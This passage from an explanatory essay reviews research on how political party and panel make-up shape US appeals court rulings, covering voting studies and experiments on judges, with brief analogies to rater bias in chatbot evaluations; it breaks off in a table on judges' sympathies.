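Majority voting would produce some of this spread even if judges ignored one another. If each of three judges independently votes liberal with probability p, the panel rules liberal with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance of three liberal votes plus the chance of exactly two. In the areas where panels differed, Democratic appointees voted liberal 50% of the time and Republican appointees 34%. The formula predicts liberal rulings from 50% of all-Democratic panels and 27% of all-Republican ones, a gap of 23 points. The actual figures were 64% and 29%, a gap of 35 points, so majority voting alone does not explain all of the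 spread.

The averages also conceal large differences between areas, as this selection shows.

| Area | Liberal votes, Republican appointees | Liberal votes, Democratic appointees | Liberal rulings, all-Republican panels | Liberal rulings, all-Democratic panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 48% | 74% | 37% | 85% |
| Environmental regulation | 46% | 64% | 27% | 72% |
| Sex discrimination | 35% | 51% | 31% | 75% |
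| Disability discrimination | 26% | 43% | 18% | 50% |
| Abortion | 49% | 70% | 53% | 78% |
| Capital punishment | 20% | 42% | 18% | 33% |
| Criminal appeals | 33% | 36% | 31% | 34% |
| Takings | 23% | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| Commerce Clause | 95% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The party effect also varied by region. It was under 8 points in three of the twelve regional courts but 27 points in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

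### Where the hypotheses failed

Sunstein and colleagues found no meaningful party effect in criminal appeals, takings or Commerce Clause cases, and no panel effect either. The criminal result surprised them because they had expected Democratic appointees to be more sympathetic to defendants. They had also taken the criminal cases from only three courts, picking ones that lawyers consider especially divided.

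They suggest two explanations. Precedent may have been clear enough that ideology had little effect, or the two parties' appointees may have agreed about what the law should be. In Commerce Clause cases, for instance, the Supreme Court had signalled for decades that judges should rarely strike down federal laws. Criminal defendants seldom pay for their own appeals, so they bring many hopeless ones that any judge would reject. Only the first explanation involves professional discipline, because judges who already agree have no preferences to set aside.

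Abortion and capital punishment cases showed a party effect but no panel effect. Democratic appointees voted for abortion rights 68% of the time when sitting with two Republican appointees and 73% with two Democratic ones. Republican appointees did so close to 50% of the time, whoever sat with them. Sunstein and colleagues think judges' convictions on these two subjects are strong enough to withstand the influence of the other judges on the panel.

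Some of the areas that Sunstein and colleagues list as supporting their hypotheses support them only weakly. They had expected Republican appointees to be friendlier to Contracts Clause claims, but Democratic appointees accepted 30% of them and Republican appointees 24%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They still count this area as support, although only its panel effect clearly fits their hypotheses. In race discrimination cases, Republican appointees voted for plaintiffs more often on all-Republican panels (43%) than when they sat with Democratic appointees, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

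### From contested cases to nearly all cases

Sunstein and colleagues expected party to matter far less outside the controversial areas they had chosen. Cohen (2025) tested this in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, using about 640,000 published and unpublished decisions from 1985 to 2020. She found that a panel's political make-up was associated with the outcome in categories that together cover about 90% of all cases.

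Cohen (2024), a working paper with the same title and slightly more cases, gives the details. Most appeals are between a party that judges might see as weaker and a stronger one, such as a prisoner and prison officials. Cohen counted a win for the weaker side if it appealed and the panel changed the ruling or sent it back, or if the stronger side appealed and the panel left the ruling alone.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Weaker side wins, all-Republican panels | Weaker side wins, all-Democratic panels |
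|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants against the government | 199,000 | 11% | 16% |
| Prisoners against officials | 125,000 | 14% | 17% |
| Individuals against institutions | 102,000 | 25% | 33% |
| Immigrants against the government | 57,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Private parties against the US government | 56,000 | 18% | 27% |
| Petitions made directly to an appeals court | 12,000 | 7% | 8% |
| All six types | 553,000 | 15% | 20% |

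Cohen then adjusted for the court and year, the type of case, and the gender, race and experience of the judges. After adjustment, the weaker side's chance of winning was about 13% before an all-Republican panel and 20% before an all-Democratic one, an increase of 7 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms.

A general readiness to overturn rulings cannot fully explain why Democratic appointees side with the weaker party more often. Such readiness would usually help the weaker side, which brings most of the appeals. But when the stronger side appealed, Cohen found that panels with more Democratic appointees overturned fewer rulings, both in criminal cases and in disputes between individuals and institutions. Readiness to overturn does seem to play a part in roughly 80,000 civil cases between two individuals or two institutions, where neither side is obviously weaker and all-Democratic panels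 still overturned more rulings.

The 90% figure is the share of cases in categories where Cohen found some association. It does not mean that politics decides 90% of cases. Out of 100 appeals with a weaker side, all-Republican panels would rule for that side in about 13 and all-Democratic panels in about 20. Even if the two kinds of panel never ruled for the weaker side in the same appeal, only 33 of the 100 would end differently, and the true number is probably much lower because some appeals are plainly stronger than others. This also compares extremes, since about 70% of cases go to mixed panels, which have at least one appointee from each party. Cohen stresses that political affiliation influences outcomes but does not determine them, and that legal rules, precedent and the lower court's findings of fact are likely to matter substantially.

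Her results do undermine the assumption that partisan differences are confined to controversial or published cases. In civil cases with a weaker side, replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raised that side's chances of winning by 44% to 47% in relative terms, whether or not the subject was ideologically controversial. The relative increase was also similar in published and unpublished cases, at 45% and 47%. But the increase was about 13 percentage points in published cases and 5 in unpublished ones, because the weaker side wins far fewer unpublished cases under any panel.

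She also found a party effect in criminal appeals, where Sunstein and colleagues had not. Their sample had 1,176 decisions from three courts, and hers had about 199,000 from twelve. A gap of a few percentage points can easily go undetected in the smaller sample. Similarly, when Republican and Democratic raters appear to agree in a neutrality test of a few hundred chatbot answers, the test may have missed a small gap between them.

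Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, DC, had argued that politics is irrelevant to most appeals. One of their main reasons was that panels rarely divide, which Edwards took as a sign that appointees of both parties usually agree on what the law requires. Panels were unanimous in about 97% of Cohen's cases, but when she repeated her analysis using only those cases, the make-up of the panel still predicted the outcome. Three Democratic appointees may all agree that a prisoner should win when three Republican appointees would all have ruled the other way. Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence of neutrality, especially when all its members were appointed by presidents of the same party.

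### Reviewing a judge from the other party

Cohen and Dehejia asked whether panels also treat trial judges differently according to who appointed them. In published decisions since 2000, all-Republican panels were 3.5 percentage points more likely to overturn a Democratic appointee's ruling than a Republican appointee's, and all-Democratic panels favored Democratic appointees by the same margin. Panels overturned roughly 37% of rulings in such cases, so the difference is noticeable but not large. It was absent before 2000 but appeared in later decisions even among judges who had joined the bench before then, so more partisan appointments are not the only cause.

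Legal philosophy, rather than partisanship, could explain why appeals judges favour trial judges of their own party. An all-Republican panel may overturn more rulings by Democratic appointees than by Republican ones because it disagrees with their reasoning more often. Cohen and Dehejia answer that a difference in philosophy should matter more in ideologically controversial cases, but they found similar effects in controversial and routine ones. They conclude that political affinity explains at least part of the pattern. Cohen's larger study weakens this argument because it found that Democratic and Republican appointees also differ in routine cases, for example in their sympathy for the weaker side. A cleaner test would be to show judges the same ruling under different trial judges' names.

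### A gap that has widened since the 1970s

In *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) studied panels in about 380,000 published cases from 1925 to 2025. A language model coded each outcome as liberal or conservative using rules originally written for human coders. The rules are mechanical, which makes the codes misleading for some subjects. For example, a win for a gun owner who invokes the Second Amendment counts as liberal.

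A panel's party make-up made little difference to outcomes until the middle of the twentieth century. The estimated gap in the rate of conservative outcomes between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels then grew from about 5 percentage points in 1970 to about 20 by 2025. Judges swore the same oath throughout, so the oath alone cannot explain why the gap was once so small. The parties' appointees may have been more alike then, or the courts may have heard fewer cases that divided them.

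Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler compared panels from 2017 to 2025 within the same court and year. All-Democratic panels reached conservative outcomes in about 46% of cases. One Republican appointee raised that figure by 7 percentage points, two by 16 and three by 22.

They mainly wanted to know whether Donald Trump's appointees differ from those of other Republican presidents. They found no statistically significant difference in outcomes. Replacing another Republican president's appointee with one of Trump's changed the share of conservative outcomes by an estimated 1.5 percentage points at most. With all panel types combined, the study would very probably have detected an average difference of 2 points.

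On panels with two Democratic appointees, Trump appointees were about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than other Republican appointees, because they dissented more often. Other Republican appointees wrote dissents in about 3.4% of cases on such panels, and the rate for Trump appointees was about 4.5 points higher. A lone dissent doesn't change the outcome, so the difference appeared in votes but not in rulings. On all-Republican panels, the two groups voted alike.

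These findings hold up fairly well. The difference in dissents shrank by more than half, but did not disappear, when the quarter of judges who dissented most often were left out. The difference in votes appeared under five of six ways of coding a decision's direction but was not statistically significant under the sixth, so the result depends somewhat on the coding rules.

An average over all published cases can also hide differences on particular subjects. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler estimate that in lawsuits challenging gun laws, Trump appointees were about 12 percentage points more likely than other Republican appointees to side with the challenger, after accounting for differences between cases. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 26 cases with divided votes. Trump appointees were also more favourable to Christians bringing religious liberty claims and less favourable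 to immigrants.

### Votes on Trump's own policies

The New York Times found a much starker pattern when it examined every ruling on Trump's second-term agenda between January 20 and December 31, 2025, more than 500 orders in all. According to ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026), his appeals court appointees voted 133 times to let his policies take effect and 12 times against (92% support). Appeals judges appointed by other Republican presidents supported him less often, as did Trump's own trial court appointees.

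The newspaper's count and the larger study can both be right. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler averaged over tens of thousands of published cases, most of which had nothing to do with the president who appointed the judges. The newspaper counted 145 votes by Trump appointees in disputes over Trump's own programme. A difference confined to such disputes would barely affect the average.

The 92% figure may partly reflect which cases the judges heard. People who challenge a federal policy often have some choice about where to sue, and the government decides which of its defeats to appeal, so the cases may differ from one appeals court to another. If Trump appointees sat more often in courts that heard weaker challenges, they would support the administration more often even if they judged each challenge as their colleagues did. Comparing judges within the same court, or better still on the same panel,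 would remove much of this problem.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how often the administration should have won. If the law was on its side in 90% of appeals, a judge who supported it 92% of the time was about right, and judges who supported it much less often were too hard on it. If the law was on its side in half of them, the judge who supported it 92% of the time was too favourable, and judges who supported it about half the time were closer to right. Trump did win about half of the appeals court rulings, but that can't be used as the correct rate because it comes from the same judges whose neutrality is in question. Similarly, when Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is slanted, the disagreement alone does not show which group is mistaken.

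Even a fair comparison would not show why Trump appointees vote as they do. They may favour the president who chose them, or they may sincerely believe that the Constitution gives any president broad powers. Their votes on similar uses of power by a Democratic president would help to separate these explanations, since judges who hold that belief should support those uses too.

By contrast, a 2026 study by Ethan Boldt and colleagues, cited by Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, found no partisan differences in how trial judges in Washington, DC, sentenced people for the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Trump's supporters had carried out the attack, and presidents of both parties, including Trump, had appointed the judges. The study covers only one trial court, and by the time of sentencing, guilt is settled and federal guidelines recommend a range of punishments. Still, few subjects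 could be more politically charged, and a judge who wanted to help one side had some freedom to do so in choosing each sentence.

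## Why judges vote differently with different colleagues

Random assignment of judges to panels shows that colleagues influence a judge's vote, but not how. A judge might change her vote because she heard a better legal argument, as her oath requires, or because she wanted to avoid extra work, which violates the oath. The court's records look the same in both cases.

### One vote, several explanations

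Suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer, claiming it refused to promote her because she is a woman. The trial judge dismisses the case for lack of evidence, and she appeals. The panel consists of Judge Cole, a Democratic appointee, and Judges Adams and Baker, both Republican appointees. After the hearing, Cole thinks a jury should decide the case, while Adams and Baker think the trial judge was right. A month later, all three sign an opinion in favour of the employer.

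Adams may have persuaded Cole. Perhaps he pointed to an earlier ruling that a worker must offer evidence that the employer's stated reason was false, and Cole reread the file, found no such evidence and changed her mind.

Or Cole may still disagree but have decided not to say so. A dissent would take days to write, would not get the worker a trial, and might annoy two colleagues she will sit with again. She may also have agreed to sign only if Adams deleted a paragraph that would have made later discrimination claims harder to win. Sunstein and colleagues call a judge's decision to join the others a "collegial concurrence," whether the judge was persuaded or thought dissent was not worth the trouble. They acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

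In each version, a researcher would record a unanimous decision and a conservative vote by a Democratic appointee. Cole's later votes might help tell the versions apart. If Adams changed Cole's understanding of the law, Cole should apply that new understanding even when she sits with two other Democratic appointees. But a published opinion binds later panels, so Cole might follow this one without ever having agreed with it.

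### What each explanation predicts

The panel could also have ruled for the worker, with Cole winning over Adams and Baker. A full account of panel effects has to explain both outcomes. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, whose predictions partly differ.

| Explanation | Why votes change | Whose votes change | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A colleague raises a fact or argument that the others missed | Anyone's | When the judges notice different things |
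| Avoiding dissent | Dissenting costs time and goodwill | Mainly the lone judge's | When judges are busy or often sit together |
| Group polarisation | Like-minded judges reinforce one another's views | Those of judges on one-party panels | When nobody from the other side is present |
| Whistleblowing | A lone judge can expose a departure from the law | The majority's | When the law favours the lone judge's side |
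| Strategy | Judges anticipate what a reviewing court would do | Anyone's | When that court is closer to the lone judge than to the majority |

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favoured, and agreement makes them more confident.

### Why the majority moves too

*Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* (Kim, 2009) shows that judges in the majority also vote differently depending on their colleagues. In 787 sex discrimination decisions from 1995 to 2002, Republican appointees voted for the plaintiff 26% of the time on all-Republican panels and 38% of the time with one Democratic colleague, even though the two Republican appointees could have outvoted that colleague. This suggests that judges don't go along with their colleagues only to avoid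 writing a dissent, since that would change only the lone judge's vote.

Dissent can still explain the shift if it also burdens the majority. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) argues that the judge who writes the majority opinion often has to revise it to answer a dissent, and may resent the criticism. A lone judge who cares strongly about a case can therefore threaten to impose that burden on colleagues who care less.

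The warehouse worker's case could go like this, using invented numbers. Suppose Cole cares enough to write a dissent if she is outvoted. Adams would put in up to 2 units of effort to get a ruling for the employer, and Baker up to 3, but answering Cole's dissent would take each of them 4. Adams therefore votes with Cole. Baker would now have to write a dissent himself, which would take more than 3 units, so he joins them. The worker gets her trial by a unanimous vote, although two of the three judges still think she should lose under the law.

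This result is more moderate than the one Adams and Baker would have reached with a third Republican appointee, yet none of the judges set ideology aside. Cole pressed for the outcome she wanted, and the others decided that fighting for theirs was not worth the trouble. Many such concessions could make mixed panels look impartial. In Kim's data, plaintiffs won 26% of cases before all-Republican panels and 79% before all-Democratic ones, but 38% or 49% before mixed panels, depending on which party had the majority. The rates for mixed panels may be no closer to what the law required, since nobody knows how many of these plaintiffs should have won.

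There is decent evidence that judges dislike dissenting. Epstein and colleagues found dissents in only 2.6% of appeals court cases, compared with 62% of a sample of Supreme Court cases. Appeals judges write an average of 54 signed opinions a year, while justices write only 8 to 10 majority opinions, so justices have more time to dissent. The Supreme Court also hears harder cases, which must account for some of the gap. But among the appeals courts, dissents were rarer in those with heavier caseloads and in those with fewer judges, who sat together more often. Neither caseload nor the number of judges on a court should affect a judge's honest opinion of a case.

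The burden a dissent puts on the majority is harder to measure. Majority opinions in the appeals courts were about 20% longer when there was a dissent, which Epstein and colleagues use as a rough measure of the extra work. But difficult cases probably produce both longer opinions and more dissents, so some of the extra length would have been there anyway.

Supreme Court justices take a first vote at a private conference, and researchers have compared those votes with the published ones to see more directly when justices change sides. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he began in the minority, but joined the dissenters in only 3.3% of the cases where he began in the majority. A gap this wide suggests that being outnumbered influenced him, although the majority may also have had the better arguments more often.

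A unanimous vote can therefore hide disagreement. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012) found an ideological effect even in the US Supreme Court's unanimous decisions (*Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*).

Researchers disagree about whether group polarisation helps explain why one-party panels vote so differently from mixed ones. Sunstein and colleagues think it does. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein and colleagues report that judges in the minority tend to conform to the majority, but they find no group polarisation. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody observes how appeals judges would vote alone. In Kim's data, Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 79% of the time on all-Democratic panels and 52% when one colleague was a Republican appointee. If they would have voted for the plaintiff 52% of the time alone, like-minded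 colleagues made them more extreme, but if they would have done so 79% of the time, the Republican appointee made them more moderate.

### A colleague who can point to the law

*Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) studied what judges do when a legal rule conflicts with their politics. It examined the *Chevron* rule, which told judges to accept a federal agency's interpretation of an unclear law if the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court established the rule in 1984 and abandoned it in 2024. The rule helped liberals when an agency set a strict pollution limit and conservatives when the agency set a lax one.

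Cross and Tiller gathered decisions from 1991 to 1995 in which the appeals court in Washington, DC, cited the rule. They coded an agency's policy as liberal if an industry group challenged it, and usually as conservative if a public interest group or an individual did. They counted how often panels accepted the agency's interpretation in 155 cases.

| Panel | Agency's policy fits the majority's politics | Agency's policy conflicts with the majority's politics |
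|---|---|---|
| Three appointees of the same party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Two appointees of one party and one of the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

When an agency's policy conflicted with the majority's politics, panels were almost twice as likely to accept it if one member came from the other party. This alone does not prove whistleblowing, because that member presumably liked the policy, and any kind of influence on the majority would have had the same effect.

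When the policy suited the majority, the lone judge presumably wanted the agency to lose, but the rule favoured the majority. If judges merely compromised, mixed panels should have accepted the agency's interpretation less often than one-party panels in these cases. They accepted it slightly more often, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Lone judges seem to have influenced their colleagues only when the law supported their position.

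The sample is small. If one-party panels had accepted three more of the 21 policies they presumably disliked, their acceptance rate would have risen from 33% to 48%. The *Chevron* rule also let judges reject an interpretation that contradicted a clear statute, so judges who rejected a policy were not necessarily disobeying the rule.

Cross and Tiller doubt that lone judges succeeded mainly by threatening to alert the Supreme Court. The Court reviews very few cases, and it was fairly conservative at the time, so Republican majorities had little to fear from it. Yet they often accepted liberal policies. A few moderate Republican appointees do not explain this either. No Republican appointee sat on even half of the panels that accepted such policies, and the one who sat on the most, David Sentelle, had a reputation as a firm conservative.

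Cross and Tiller think it more likely that the lone judge makes the other two see that they have been disregarding the law without realising it. Once the two can no longer easily justify the result, they often abandon it. If so, they follow the law against their preferences, but they need a colleague with different politics to correct their motivated reasoning.

Wald and Edwards, both former chief judges of the same court, rejected the theory. Wald wrote that threats of dissent "are not particularly effective in changing a panel's course", and Edwards called the hypothesis "absurd". Wald's objection applies to threats but not to reminders, and a reminder is close to Edwards's description of judges persuading one another. Another reason to discount both objections is that judges often fail to recognize their own motivated reasoning.

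### Judges who anticipate review

After a panel rules, the losing party can ask all of the court's active judges to rehear the case. They do so in fewer than 1% of cases. Even so, a panel's majority may moderate its ruling if it expects the full court to side with the lone judge.

Kim tested this in the sex discrimination cases by counting how often judges voted against the usual direction of their party's appointees. She compared mixed panels where the reviewing court was ideologically closer to the lone judge with those where it was closer to the majority. When the full appeals court was closer to the lone judge, the majority voted against their party's usual direction more often and the lone judge did so less often. The Supreme Court's position made no difference.

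Kim concludes that panel effects do not come only from what happens among the three judges. But persuasion could still explain part of them. A mostly Democratic court has probably produced precedents that help a judge like Cole, which would give her better arguments as well as a more believable threat.

Linkous and Tiller argue in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that Kim was wrong to reject whistleblowing theory and neglected the influence of legal rules. Kim replies in *Exploring Panel Effects* that she never set out to test the theory. Her result and Cross and Tiller's do not refute each other, because her comparison depended on the politics of the reviewing court and theirs depended on which side the law favoured.

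Kastellec (2011), in *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, considered both reviewing courts together. He used 2,100 published decisions in areas of law where earlier research had found panel effects. The decisions dated from 1986 to 2005, when the Supreme Court was fairly conservative. Here are his estimates of how often judges in a panel's majority voted liberally.

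| Panel's majority | Majority on the full appeals court | Third judge from the same party | Third judge from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Republican | 67% | 48% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 62% | 52% |
| Republican | Republican | 27% | 34% |
| Republican | Democratic | about 35% | about 35% |

A lone Republican appointee had the most influence when both the full court and the Supreme Court leaned Republican, as the strategic explanation predicts. But that explanation cannot account for the influence of lone Democratic appointees on Republican-majority courts. Their colleagues voted liberally about 7 percentage points more often, even though no reviewing court was likely to back the Democratic appointee. Something within the panel must have caused this, whether persuasion or a wish to avoid an argument.

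The strategic explanation has other difficulties. Lone Democratic appointees should have had more influence when the full court was mostly Democratic, but Kastellec found no effect there, though his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of 7 points. The evidence that lone Republican appointees had more influence on Republican-majority courts than on Democratic-majority ones is also fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but not in one of his alternative analyses.

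Later research gives strategy more support. Hinkle, Nelson and Hazelton (2020), in *Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review*, studied police search cases from 1953 to 2010 and found some evidence for going along, persuasion and strategy. Strategy had the largest and most consistent effects.

Another study, *Strategic Anticipation and En Banc Oversight Procedures*, compares courts with different rules. About half of the appeals courts let a panel overturn a precedent with the full court's approval, which takes less effort than a full rehearing. The study's evidence suggests that this procedure substantially reduces ideology's influence on panels. If judges restrain themselves because colleagues can easily overrule them, some of what might look like self-control is a response to supervision.

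### When one judge is a specialist

Evaluations of AI often rely on subject experts. In *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, Miller and Curry (2017) found that knowing a field well left judges more room for politics. They studied 2,595 cases on antitrust, environmental law, securities and police searches. They counted a judge as a specialist once the judge had written far more opinions in one of these fields than random assignment would produce.

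Miller and Curry measured each judge's ideology by the politics of the president and senators behind the appointment. They compared a very liberal judge (10th percentile of conservatism) with a very conservative one (90th percentile). The conservative judge was less likely to cast a liberal vote, by 8 percentage points if both were nonspecialists and by 19 points if both were specialists.

Specialists also had more influence on their colleagues. On conservative panels without a specialist, the chance of a liberal vote was 26%. Replacing one member with a liberal nonspecialist raised it to 33%, and with a liberal specialist to 37%. Colleagues leaned towards the specialist's side even when they wrote the opinion themselves.

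Miller and Curry take this last result as a sign that specialists influence other judges through information, rather than through vote trading or deference to whoever writes the opinion, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. A busy judge might also adopt a specialist's view to save effort, without really examining it. As with Cole's vote, the record does not show whether a judge learned from a colleague or relied on one.

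Specialists may be more ideological because judges with strong views about a subject seek out opinions to write on it, rather than because expertise makes them so. When Miller and Curry analysed the four fields separately, the difference between specialists and other judges was statistically significant only in antitrust and securities. The number of opinions a judge has written is also an imperfect measure of knowledge.

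Still, a company that asks one prominent gun scholar to write its rubric on gun control should not assume that expertise will keep the scholar's politics out of the rubric, or that less expert raters will notice if they get in. A second expert with opposing views might help, but the court data cannot show whether this works, because in all 31 cases where two specialists sat together, they leaned the same way.

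## Experiments on sitting judges

Experimenters can fill this gap in the court records by writing two versions of a case that differ only in which political side benefits. They give each version to a random half of the judges and compare the rulings.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, had already run an experiment of this kind on ordinary Americans, which his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes in *They saw a statutory ambiguity*. In it, 200 people watched a video of a protest and decided whether the protesters had threatened bystanders, as the police claimed. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. The others believed they were outside a recruitment centre, opposing the US military's ban on openly gay members. People with opposing values disagreed about what the protesters had done even when they believed they were watching the same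 protest. So did people who shared the same values but believed they were watching different protests.

### One legal problem with two political sides

Judges may not share the bias found in the public, because legal training and court procedure exist partly to counter it. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges all served on state courts, about half on trial courts and half on appeals courts. Everyone read two short cases and ruled on them as if they were the judge.

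In the case called Littering, a group had left 400 reusable water dispensers in a desert wildlife refuge on the Mexican border. The law prohibited "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" there. The group argued that it had not thrown the dispensers away, because people would keep using them. Half the participants read that the group were construction workers who would drink the water while building a fence to keep out illegal immigrants. The other half read that they were aid workers who had left the water for migrants crossing the desert.

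In the case called Disclosure, a police officer had leaked confidential information from an investigation. The law punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks. The officer knew the information was confidential but said he did not know about the ban, so participants had to decide whether "knowingly" required knowledge of the law itself. In one version, he had warned a centre offering information on abortion that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned a religious centre offering alternatives to abortion that an applicant belonged to a pro-choice group.

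The wording of each law allowed either ruling. The Supreme Court has read "knowingly" both ways in cases about different statutes. But the right reading should not depend on whether the defendants were building a fence or helping migrants.

Kahan and colleagues measured each person's worldview on two scales rather than asking about party, using four statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." One scale runs from hierarchical (authority should follow established social roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves, without interference) to communitarian. Participants answered these questions last, so that the questions would not make them think about politics before they ruled.

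The researchers expected Littering to divide hierarchical individualists from egalitarian communitarians, who tend to disagree about immigration. They expected Disclosure to divide hierarchical communitarians from egalitarian individualists, who tend to disagree about abortion.

### Measuring the shift towards one's own side

The measure is how far the probability of finding a violation shifts in the direction a person's worldview favours. Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists found a violation in Littering when the defendants were aid workers, compared with 41% when they were fence builders, a shift of 36 percentage points. Egalitarian communitarians shifted 22 points the other way, from 52% for the aid workers to 74% for the fence builders. The two shifts average 29 points.

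If H and E are the shares of hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who find a violation, the average can be written as:

½ [(H for aid workers − H for fence builders) + (E for fence builders − E for aid workers)]

A difference in legal philosophy that applies equally to both defendants cancels out of this formula. If hierarchical individualists are stricter about littering, H rises by the same amount in both versions and the result does not change. A sympathy that everybody shares also cancels out. If both groups go easier on the aid workers by 10 points, one shift grows by 10 and the other shrinks by 10. The formula detects only the two groups moving in opposite directions, each towards its own side.

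The measure also equals the average gap between the two groups, counted as positive when each group favours its own side. For the public, the gaps were 25 points for the aid workers and 33 for the fence builders, which again average 29. This allows a rough comparison with the party effects in voting studies.

### What the four groups did

Kahan and colleagues set out four competing hypotheses. To distinguish between them, they also asked every participant to rate the danger of things such as global warming, nuclear power, marijuana legalisation and teenage pregnancy.

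| Hypothesis | Rulings on the two cases | Opinions about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal vulnerability | Worldview affects everyone | Worldview affects everyone |
| General immunity from legal training | Judges and lawyers resist | Judges and lawyers resist |
| Domain-specific immunity | Judges and lawyers resist | Worldview affects everyone |
| Acquired neutrality from the habit of judging | Only judges resist | Judges might resist, lawyers do not |

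Here are the estimated shifts in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. They come from a statistical model that compares people moderately far from the average on both worldview scales.

| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

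The judges' negative average means they moved slightly against their own side, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The difference between judges and the public was 27 points, give or take 14, which is too large to easily be chance and rules out universal vulnerability for rulings on these two cases.

Lawyers did about as well as judges. The gap was 8 points, with a margin of error of 19, so the experiment is not good evidence that years of deciding cases add anything to a lawyer's training. The students' result is harder to interpret because their average is statistically compatible both with no bias and with as much bias as the public showed. The researchers' best guess is that worldview affected students about half as much as it affected the public.

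Judges and lawyers also agreed with one another far more than members of the public did. Clear majorities of judges and lawyers found no violation in both versions of Littering and a violation in both versions of Disclosure. The public split almost evenly, except that 65% ruled against the aid workers.

The agreement disappeared when the questions were not about law. On global warming, marijuana and the other risks, judges and lawyers divided by worldview, as the public did. The public was more divided than the legal groups over environmental risks, but less divided over risks such as marijuana and teenage pregnancy. There was no sign that legal training had made anyone's general opinions less political.

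### Situation sense and its limits

These results fit domain-specific immunity, the idea that professionals resist political bias in the kind of judgement they are trained for, but not elsewhere. Kahan and colleagues explain this resistance with "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for an ability, gained through training and experience, to recognise what type of dispute a case is and which facts matter to it. Llewellyn used the idea to explain why lawyers agree so often when legal rules leave so much open.

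Strong chess players have a similar skill. They win mainly by recognising promising positions from thousands of hours of play, not by calculating more moves ahead. On this account, an experienced judge reading Littering focuses on whether someone who means to reuse a container has "deposited debris", and pays little attention to the fence. A member of the public without such a pattern to follow is more likely to notice whose side the defendants are on.

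This explanation differs from the common idea that professionals overcome bias by thinking harder. Kahan's earlier research found that people who are better at analytical reasoning are often more divided over issues such as climate change, perhaps because they are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence. Judges score well above the public on a standard test of such reasoning, so if that skill were all that legal training gave them, they might have done worse than the public.

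The experiment showed that judges and lawyers resisted bias, but it did not test situation sense directly, so it could not show which mental process protected them. The groups also differed in more than training, because people are not randomly assigned to become judges.

The judges may have resisted the pull of politics, but their legal training may also have given them a ready answer that politics had little chance to influence. Of the lawyers whom Disclosure was expected to divide, between 82% and 95% found a violation, whatever their worldview and whichever version they read. Law students learn that ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse, so most of these lawyers probably thought the answer was fairly clear. When nearly everyone agrees, there is little room for ideological differences to show.

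Either way, the protection probably does not extend to most evaluations of chatbots. A judge who scores an answer on climate change is not interpreting a statute, and judges were divided over climate change. Experienced raters might eventually develop a situation sense, but according to the theory, experts develop it by learning from their successes and failures. Raters have little chance to do that when nobody can check their scores against an agreed standard.

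Kahan and colleagues found that the public split along cultural lines over cases on which judges of different worldviews agreed. They conclude that people will sometimes accuse a judge of bias because a ruling went against their group, even when the judge decided it impartially. In polls, about three-quarters of Americans have said that judges' politics influence their rulings. They may be right, but the polls are not good evidence of it. Users who are sure that a chatbot favours the other side may also be right, but their certainty is not good evidence either.

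### Sympathies that judges share

Other experiments on judges had less reassuring results. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, tested with Rachlinski and Guthrie whether judges can ignore their feelings about the people in a case. The researchers gave judges short written cases at the start of training sessions, before explaining what the research was about. Nearly everyone present took part, anonymously, so the samples were not limited to judges with a special interest in psychology.

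Each judge read one of at least two versions of a case. The table gives the results of the six experiments. The figures for the strip-search case come from versions in which a single person sued.

| Case | Judges | Outcome | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant pasted a false visa into a real passport | 508 | Ruled that this was forgery of an identity document | Father trying to pay for his daughter's transplant: 44% | Man hired by a drug cartel to hunt someone down: 60% |
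| Marijuana user got a doctor's statement only after arrest | 138 | Dismissed the charge | Accountant dying of bone cancer: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% |
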